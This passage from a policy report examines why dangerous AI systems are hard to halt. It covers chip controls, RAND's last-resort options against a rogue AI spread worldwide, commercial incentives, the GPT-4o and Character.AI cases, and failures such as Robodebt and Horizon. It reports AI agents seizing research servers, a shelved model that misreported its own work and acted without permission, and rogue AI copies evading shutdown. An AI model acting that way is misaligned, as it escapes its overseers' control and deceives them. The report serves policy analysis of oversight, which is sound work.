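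Forrester also suggests that companies explore running models on their own machines to avoid outside control. That would protect them from another order like the one in June, but it would make a dangerous model harder to halt.

### Open-weight models in many hands

Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so copies can spread widely before anyone discovers a danger. Users also alter the models, and *Beyond the binary* notes that thousands of versions with every safeguard deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face. A search for exact copies of the original files would miss these altered versions.

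Download sites can remove a model, and cloud providers can refuse to run it. Existing copies would still work, but these steps might be enough to stop people with little expertise or no suitable hardware. They would also take the model away from researchers studying the danger. This matters because, as UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out, open parameters let many outsiders test a model for weaknesses.

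The best time to prevent harm is therefore before a model's parameters are released. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list two ideas that might make a release less risky: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that users cannot retrain to unlock dangerous abilities. They judged that neither had a working prototype. Developers who want to be able to halt a model completely still have to keep its parameters private.

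### Controlling the chips

If responders cannot retrieve the copies, they can try to deprive them of computing power. Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out what governments would need for this. Their paper is mainly about a global halt to AI development, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues may be necessary. Such a halt is a far larger task than stopping one model, but many of the same tools would help in an emergency.

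Governments would need to know where advanced AI chips are, be able to cut off their use, and confirm that the work has stopped. The table shows how Barnett and colleagues rated some of the tools in July 2025.

| Purpose | No technical obstacle | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Chips that securely report their location |
| Cutting off computing | Restrictions at the data centre | Restrictions built into chips, limits on personal computers |
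| Confirming a stop | Continuous monitoring of data centres, checks that a chip factory has closed | AI auditors that detect prohibited work |

Restrictions at a data centre could include switching off its chips or limiting the connections between them. Controls inside the chips would reach further. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Axios reported that versions of this technology already exist but would need better protection against tampering. That assessment is more hopeful than the one Barnett and colleagues gave.

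Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a site has shut down completely, because they can see that the machines are off. If the site stays open for permitted work, they have to work out what the chips are computing, which is much harder. However, a complete shutdown also stops every harmless use of the machines.

These ratings cover technology, not politics. Inspecting a data centre is technically simple, but a government needs another country's consent to inspect one there. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. They still want governments to start tracking chips soon, because tracking gets harder as more chips spread around the world. Limits on training would not stop a dangerous model that already exists, so during an incident officials would have to control where models run.

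### On machines nobody has identified

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a real attack like this, officials might not know which company to order to stop.

Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the system through its network addresses. In the best case, it would be running in a few data centres that responders could quickly shut down. In the worst case, copies would be spread across personal computers, and finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible." To slow the spread in the meantime, cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work sites could check that their customers were real people, which would make it harder for the system to rent computers or earn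 money.

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containing the system and then removing it. Containment targets what an AI system needs to operate at scale, including data centres, networks and electricity. Responders would start with the narrowest measures, such as isolating particular machines, and move to wider shutdowns only if those failed. They would have to remove the system before lifting the restrictions, because a single surviving copy could spread again.

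### RAND's last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three extreme measures. The paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

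One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and nobody can know how well the pulses would work without detonating a weapon. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and respond. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

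Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. The United States could try to disable the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them abroad. Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. However, stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and software can connect without it.

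Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest of these would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. The rogue AI would also remain on the machines it already occupied, and the people trying to remove it would have to coordinate without the internet.

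The third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. Some would spread across computers and use up the processing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other two, partly because defenders could give their systems whole data centres to run on. But such systems are still speculative, and a failure could leave responders with a second system to stop. Developers might also have to choose between keeping them under control and making them independent enough to succeed.

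Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so its conclusion doesn't mean that every rogue system would be unstoppable. Where responders can identify the machines, Vermeer expects local measures to do less collateral damage than a nuclear pulse. To use them in several countries at once, governments would need to agree beforehand on who will act and how they will communicate.

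## Why companies, users and governments keep systems running

A developer that could switch off a model within hours may still have strong reasons not to. Customers and governments have their own reasons to keep it running.

### Revenue, and bills that continue during a halt

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $184 million a day. If all of Anthropic's models went offline for 19 days, as Fable 5 did in the summer, the company would lose about $3.5 billion in sales. The order that took Fable 5 offline cost far less because customers could go back to older models.

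Anthropic would still have to pay many of its bills during a halt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that the $895.4 billion covers purchases and leases, and that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing. At the third quarter's pace, the commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing quickly, and it had no operating profit that quarter to absorb a setback.

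A developer that halts a dangerous model loses the income from it but still owes rent on the data centres, which gives the developer a reason to keep the model running. Money already spent is not a reason, since it is gone either way.

The commitments also give other companies a stake in a developer's growth. OpenAI has signed computing deals that assume annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and Nvidia and Oracle depend on it to honour them. In the quarter that article covered, OpenAI had nearly $7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated in July that hopes for AI supported roughly 40% of the stock market. People who never use a chatbot may therefore fear for their pensions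 if a government threatens the industry, although halting one model would put only a small part of that value at risk.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Axios describes the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped.

Suppose companies A and B run similar risky systems for a year. Each earns $8 billion if both keep their systems running, but a company that runs its system alone earns $12 billion. Each running system adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $50 billion. The table shows A's expected result in billions of dollars.

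| | B stops | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0 | −5 |
| **A keeps running** | +7 | −2 |

A does better by running its system whether or not B stops, and B reasons the same way. Both therefore keep their systems running and expect to lose $2 billion each, although they would lose nothing if both stopped.

A company may still stop despite competition. If A found that its own system carried a 30% chance of disaster, running it would have an expected cost of $15 billion, more than A could earn even without a competitor, so A would stop even if its competitor did not. At the original 10% risk, liability could have the same effect if courts would make A pay for another $100 billion of harm to other people. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters.

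Developers' staff describe their situation similarly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI has since called for "government interventions that shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In terms of the table, these companies want somebody to change the numbers for everyone at once.

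Governments face the same problem with one another. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September of an AI pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a serious objection to a long national pause in development, but a much weaker one to halting one dangerous model for a few weeks. The administration Bessent serves did that in June, and other American frontier models stayed online throughout.

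### Dependence and Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why societies tend to act late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

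Businesses are adopting AI fast enough for this to matter within months. Daily Tribune's *Anthropic hits $30B run rate* (April 2026) reported that more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, twice as many as a few months before.

The rule for acting under uncertainty helps to distinguish dependence from growth in use. In the hospital example, a $10 million suspension that might prevent $190 million in harm had a threshold of 5%. If twice as many patients used the system, both figures would double and the threshold would stay at 5%. But if the hospitals cut the staff who used to check doses by hand, a suspension might cost $40 million while the preventable harm stayed at $190 million. The threshold would then rise to about 17%, so officials would need a probability of danger more than three times as high to justify stopping a system that was no safer.

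Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and make decisions that they could later reverse cheaply. For a hospital, that might mean keeping some of those staff or a tested fallback. Either costs money even when nothing goes wrong, so a manager under pressure to save will be tempted to drop it.

### A few large winners and many people at risk

The economist Mancur Olson offered a different reason for inaction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose withdrawing a risky product would cost its maker $1 billion and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The country would gain $2 billion overall. The company would be willing to spend millions to prevent the withdrawal, but few people would give up an afternoon for $10, especially if they could leave the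 campaigning to someone else.

Campaign money for the 2026 elections partly fits Olson's theory. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. Companies thus funded a good part of both campaigns, as the theory would predict, but they disagreed about regulation.

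Organised opposition weakened the protection New York's RAISE Act gives the public, but didn't stop it from becoming law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final terms agreed with the governor reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. The November elections also showed that money doesn't guarantee votes.

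In Axios, Bores accuses technology companies of asking for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to prevent it. His example is OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments have yet to require. A company can sincerely want rules for everyone and still fight the rule that would burden it most, so its lobbying is better evidence of which limits it would accept than its statements are.

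### Governments as customers and promoters

A government that buys AI can put pressure on a developer without passing a law. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company warned that the label could cost it billions in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. Few fines under current AI laws would do as much financial damage. More than 100 business customers reportedly raised concerns about staying with Anthropic.

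But the Pentagon was punishing a company for restricting how the military could use its models. A developer that concludes that limits annoy an important customer may be slower to impose them. A government agency that relies on a model for its own security work also has a reason to oppose taking it offline. This conflict of interest is even greater when a public body runs the system itself.

Officials also want their country's AI industry to succeed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. It is hard to promote an industry and police it at the same time. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it, partly for that reason, and gave regulation to a separate body.

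### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, and it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI later said that its tests had looked good and that it had released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Users soon posted examples. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. Hardly anyone objected, because users had had the update for only a weekend and already knew the model they were getting back.

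Removing the whole model was much harder. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day, OpenAI promised to bring the model back for paying customers, and it did so within days.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and had not declared it dangerous. Users might have accepted the loss more readily if the company had given them a safety reason. Still, a scattered group of customers got a large company to reverse its decision almost at once, which is unexpected under Olson's theory. Attachment may explain it, since each of these users felt they had a great deal to lose.

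Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him, which OpenAI disputes. Seven more lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users followed in November. The plaintiffs attribute much of the danger to the same warmth that made people fond of GPT-4o. If they are right, some of the people who fought hardest to keep the model may have been among those most at risk from it.

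OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which would be 300,000 people if ChatGPT had 300 million daily users. Some users protested, as they had at the first attempt six months earlier, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Most users had moved to newer models since then, so the company had far fewer customers to lose.

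### Two years at Character.AI

Character.AI let users, including teenagers, hold long conversations with invented characters. It took far longer to change course than OpenAI did with its faulty update.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, 13, dies by suicide in Colorado |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, 14, dies by suicide in Florida |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues; the company announces new safety features |
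| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case go ahead |
| September 2025 | Peralta's family sues; the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | The company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | The limit takes full effect |

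The limit came two years after the first of these deaths and 13 months after the first lawsuit. Some of the delay was in detecting the harm, because a suicide can have many causes and Peralta's family did not sue until almost two years after her death. But the company knew what Garcia alleged from October 2024 and chose smaller changes. Each change was defensible as a first step but postponed the question of whether children should be using the product in this way at all.

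Courts added pressure slowly. Seven months into Garcia's case, the judge had decided only that most of it could continue. By the autumn of 2025, Character.AI also faced the federal inquiry and a new California law on companion chatbots. On 28 October, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the next day Character.AI announced its own limit. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families.

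The limit also cost the company less money than its importance suggests. Under 10% of users had told the company they were under 18, and adults could keep using the service as before. A company whose customers were mostly children would have given up most of its business and might have fought the limit for much longer.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability can cost a company far more than a regulator's fine. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* appeared alongside news of Meta's $18 billion child-safety settlement, which is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. That dispute was not about a frontier model, but AI companies' lawyers will have noticed the size of the settlement. Liability's main weakness is that it usually comes after years of harm. It can also discourage a company from investigating a danger,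 because a written record of it may become evidence against the company.

An insurer can ask for precautions in advance, as fire insurers ask for sprinklers. It might refuse to cover a company without a tested off switch, or charge it more. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Without cover, a company has to bear the whole loss itself, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful but leaves victims worse off if it cannot pay.

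### When OpenAI stopped anyway

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that companies will sometimes halt work despite these incentives. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its two-week pause in training and further restrictions came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone now adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

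OpenAI did this while its main competitor carried on, although in a prisoner's dilemma neither company would be expected to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

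One explanation is that the danger threatened OpenAI itself. Its agents had taken control of some of its research servers, and continuing unchanged could have damaged the company whatever Anthropic did. This resembles the example in which A stops alone because its own system is so risky. OpenAI had also committed itself in advance. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with "critical" hacking abilities, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

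Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Several senior safety and ethics staff had already left, although people change jobs for many reasons. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race between the two companies. When a developer depends on a few researchers who can easily find other work, it risks losing them if it carries on despite their disapproval.

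The pause was short and barely set OpenAI back. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released the model on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. The release came sixteen days after OpenAI announced the pause.

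Later that month OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was also better than its predecessors at difficult work, so OpenAI was giving up something it could have sold. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

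| What the company stopped | Who lost something | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's faulty update, April 2025 | Almost nobody | The previous version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 (reversed) | Users attached to it | GPT-5, which many disliked |
| Open-ended chat for minors at Character.AI | Under 10% of users, by their stated age | Other features of the app |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | Researchers, and customers waiting for Astra | Existing models |
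| GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers who had expected it | GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks old |

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra with little loss because no customer had built anything on it. Users had not lost a service that competitors could offer to replace, and the company expected its next models to be more capable anyway. In Collingridge's terms, its tests revealed the harm early enough for it to act while change was still easy. But a company that cancels a release can still use the model internally, and it gives up much less than it would by withdrawing a model that earns billions.

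A longer stop would be harder to afford. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. These factors are connected because, when tests are inconclusive, managers have to weigh an uncertain danger against a measurable loss of sales.

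## When governments ran harmful computer systems for years

A government that runs a computer system itself can stop it without a new law or a court order, and without losing sales. Yet in three well-documented cases, democratic governments, or a company one of them owned, kept harmful systems running for years after the first warnings. Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare authorities demanded money from people who often didn't owe it. The state-owned British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because an accounting system called Horizon showed missing cash. The Dutch tax office made thousands of families repay whole years of childcare benefits over small mistakes.

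| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | November 2014 (legal advice) | 1999 (faults in testing) | 2009 (legal advice) |
| First official admission | November 2019 | July 2013 (two faults) | Late 2017 (one group of families) |
| End of the harmful practice | November 2019 | 2015 (last convictions) | December 2019 |
| Warning to admission | 5 years | About 14 years | About 8 years |
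| Warning to end | 5 years | About 16 years | About 10 years |
| People harmed | More than 400,000 | About 1,000 prosecuted; about 10,000 eligible for redress | At least 10,000 families |
| Money | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts | Over £1 billion in redress by mid-2025 | At least €30,000 pledged to each family |

The early admissions in Britain and the Netherlands were narrow. The Post Office accepted in 2013 that two faults had affected 76 branches, but still defended the system as a whole. Dutch ministers apologised in 2017 to some families in one investigation and treated the matter as closed. The harm continued for about two more years in both countries.

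### Robodebt and the missing word

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records income for the whole year. Robodebt divided the yearly figure evenly among 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and the government would demand money back. People could correct the figure by providing evidence of their real earnings, but about 60% of those in the 2015 pilot didn't respond.

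The Department of Human Services, which devised the scheme, knew in 2014 from its own analysis that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff reached by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reported that in November 2014 a lawyer at the separate Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Officials there repeated the objection in January 2015.

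Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from its proposal but keeping the method. In the version that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015, the department told them that the way it assessed income would not change. The scheme began on 1 July, about eight months after the legal advice. The problem had therefore been detected before the scheme began, and all of the delay that followed was in deciding to act on it.

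By January 2017, newspapers, charities and welfare recipients were attacking Robodebt. An acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on the scheme. The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the department's permanent head had staff drop the request for fear of what the Ombudsman might learn. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was examining Robodebt at the time, and officials from both departments misled the investigation. The government also hired consultants to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of their critical report.

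The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at that point. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. If the debts built up at a steady rate, about A$1.1 billion of them came after the start of 2017.

Few officials have faced consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reported that the NACC found too little admissible evidence to prove offences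 by either. The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The royal commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the conflicting legal advice. The NACC attributed his failure to the departments that advised him.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

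In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were liable for missing money. When a software fault created a false shortfall, they had to pay it or risk prosecution for theft or false accounting. Testers had found accounting errors before the national rollout. The public inquiry concluded that senior people knew Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025).

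The courts made that fiction easier to maintain. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed the requirement, courts presumed that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. The change made sense for everyday records such as phone bills, since proving that every computer works would slow many trials. It was much less suitable when the computer's record was almost the only evidence that a crime had happened.

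The Post Office, the supposed victim, also investigated its own accusations and brought most of the prosecutions itself. An acquittal could have cast doubt on the accounts of every branch. In 2012 it hired outside accountants, Second Sight, who found faults and asked for more records. The Post Office ended their work in 2015. In 2013 a lawyer warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had not told courts about bugs he knew of, but most of the people convicted in its prosecutions did not learn of this for years.

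About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The welfare department brought roughly 100 prosecutions with the Post Office's help and was still reviewing them in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Thousands more people lost money or their business without going to court. The inquiry found that the scandal may have led to at least 13 suicides.

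The Post Office never switched Horizon off in response to these injustices, and it was still using a later version in 2025. It could have prevented much of the harm without a shutdown by halting only the use of Horizon's figures as proof of theft. Branches could have kept using the software, with little disruption to the service.

### How Dutch families lost everything over small errors

Dutch parents receive an allowance for childcare and pay part of the cost themselves. In 2009, the tax office asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, whether it could cancel the whole allowance if parents had not paid their share. He argued for judging each case separately and saw room for paying part of the allowance, but called complete cancellation "arguable". The tax office chose cancellation, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry.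 The office later also cancelled whole allowances over administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

If childcare cost €10,000 and the state paid €9,000 of it, parents who paid only €900 of their €1,000 share could have to repay the whole €9,000. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest repayment demands.

This legal advice was less clear than Australia's, and officials could reasonably have thought the strict policy lawful. They had much less excuse once they saw its effects. In late 2012, they warned the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, about far-reaching consequences for parents at one childcare agency. He wanted to collect only the unpaid contributions, but that December the country's highest administrative court upheld full repayment, and his officials told him he had no other legal option.

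He could have asked parliament to change the law. But one ministry oversaw the tax office and another oversaw childcare policy, and each left the problem to the other. The courts accepted the tax office's interpretation of the law, and the tax office then cited the courts as its reason for keeping it. The court reversed its position only in October 2019.

Families also struggled to get affordable repayment plans. The tax office refused them to anyone it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence, a label it gave to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found 94% of these labels unjustified by current standards. A 2016 internal memo had proposed automatically labeling anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests.

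The tax office used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, which makes this the closest of the three cases to modern AI. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. However, officials had written the all-or-nothing policy themselves, so even a fair model would have sent families into a process that could ruin them over a small mistake.

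Around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros after wrongful accusations of fraud, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) put the number of wrongly accused parents higher, in the tens of thousands. It also reported that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though the benefit debts may not have been the cause in every case.

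### Errors that looked like success

Officials in all three countries took the number of people they had caught as a sign that their system worked. In Australia, Human Services reported that about 80% of the first letters it sent in late 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both sides overestimated the system's accuracy, because many debts in the 80% were calculated by averaging and could also be wrong. In Britain, each conviction made the next subpostmaster's denial harder to believe. Dutch tax officials assumed that 80% of the parents in a suspect group were in the wrong, but the parliamentary inquiry found no data to support that figure.

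More cases made officials more confident in the systems without giving them independent evidence. The people best placed to report a fault were also the people accused of fraud because of these systems. Post Office helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having problems. When the Dutch Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, ministers regarded it as an isolated case. Menno Snel, the minister who took over the tax office that October, did not start to doubt this until March 2019.

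Budget targets encouraged governments to keep these systems running, much as commercial incentives keep AI products on the market. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing incorrect benefit payments. Australian ministers had promised savings from Robodebt before anyone knew whether it could lawfully produce them. In both cases, a demand for money that a family did not owe could count towards the target, so a system that made more mistakes against the public could appear to perform better.

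Savings explain the Horizon case less well. The Post Office had more to fear from publicly admitting that the system was faulty, since it relied on Horizon's figures in every branch and had already sent people to prison because of them. Each year of denial made an admission more damaging. Dutch officials likewise hesitated to compensate the first few hundred families because of the precedent it would set, rather than the immediate cost.

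### What finally stopped them

Individual tribunal victories did little to stop Robodebt. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that tribunals ruled against income averaging many times while the scheme continued. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt. The tribunals did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal to a level where losing would have set a precedent.

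In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid took test cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first claimant's debt, which left the court with little to decide. In the second case, the government had already taken the claimant's tax refund, and a dispute over interest on that money helped keep the case going. That November, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that the second claimant's debt was unlawful.

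Few people could have afforded such a case alone. The average Robodebt was roughly A$4,000, much less than a lawsuit would cost, while the government had over a billion dollars at stake. Subpostmasters had the same problem until they found one another. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and 555 eventually sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the original version of Horizon had been unreliable. The claimants settled for about £58 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes how such costs reduced the victims' settlements.

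The group lawsuit came too late to stop the prosecutions, which had ended by 2015. But it established publicly that the computer could be wrong, which helped people overturn their convictions. Better access to Fujitsu's records could have shown this a decade earlier.

Questions from reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the Dutch tax office re-examine its evidence. On 4 June 2019, the minister, Snel, learned that the tax office had wrongly treated the families in the Ombudsman's case as potential fraudsters. He then learned of similar cases but agreed to let the tax office keep collecting those debts by force. Although stopping required only an instruction, the tax office did not stop until early November, after parliament insisted and five months after Snel had understood the central problem.

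The formal inquiries all began after the worst practices had ended, too late to stop them. They gathered evidence, named those responsible and increased the pressure for compensation. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than a year after it had dropped the all-or-nothing policy.

Compensation has taken longer still. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 Robodebt victims are due to share A$475 million before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended. Many Dutch parents were still waiting in 2024. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in 2026 that a committee of British MPs had urged ministers to clear the remaining Horizon claims by the end of that year.

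### Why noticing was not enough

Many people noticed the problems, including government lawyers, two ombudsmen, tribunal members and Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer who wrote directly to the head of her department in January 2017. None of them could order a pause. An ombudsman can investigate and recommend, but the department under investigation decides what to do next. California's emergency office is in a similar position today, since it receives reports of AI incidents but cannot shut a model down.

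The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice about whether they required a change in the law. Both measures would make a problem harder to hide. But an auditor who could only report would not have fixed the main weakness, because the department already knew that its figures were wrong. Another recommendation would have done more, by stopping officials from collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. A complaint would then automatically pause the harm to that person, and officials would have to settle the dispute before continuing.

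These cases are a poor guide to some AI dangers. The calculations were simple enough for a clerk to check, but nobody can work through a frontier model's reasoning by hand, so detection could be much harder with AI. The harm was also slow and reached one household at a time. Most victims had little money or influence, and the officials in charge were unlikely to receive a demand for money themselves. If an AI agent were shutting down hospitals and banks, ministers would be in danger too and would have far more reason to act.

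Officials can still act too late when they share the danger, though. COVID-19 threatened British ministers as well, and the inquiry still concluded that they locked down a week late. Some of what went wrong with Horizon could also happen in an emergency, particularly if the organisation that built or approved a system controlled the evidence about it. The closest parallel to Horizon is AI systems that governments use to decide welfare, policing or immigration cases, where the victims may again be people officials already distrust.

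### The systems nobody investigates

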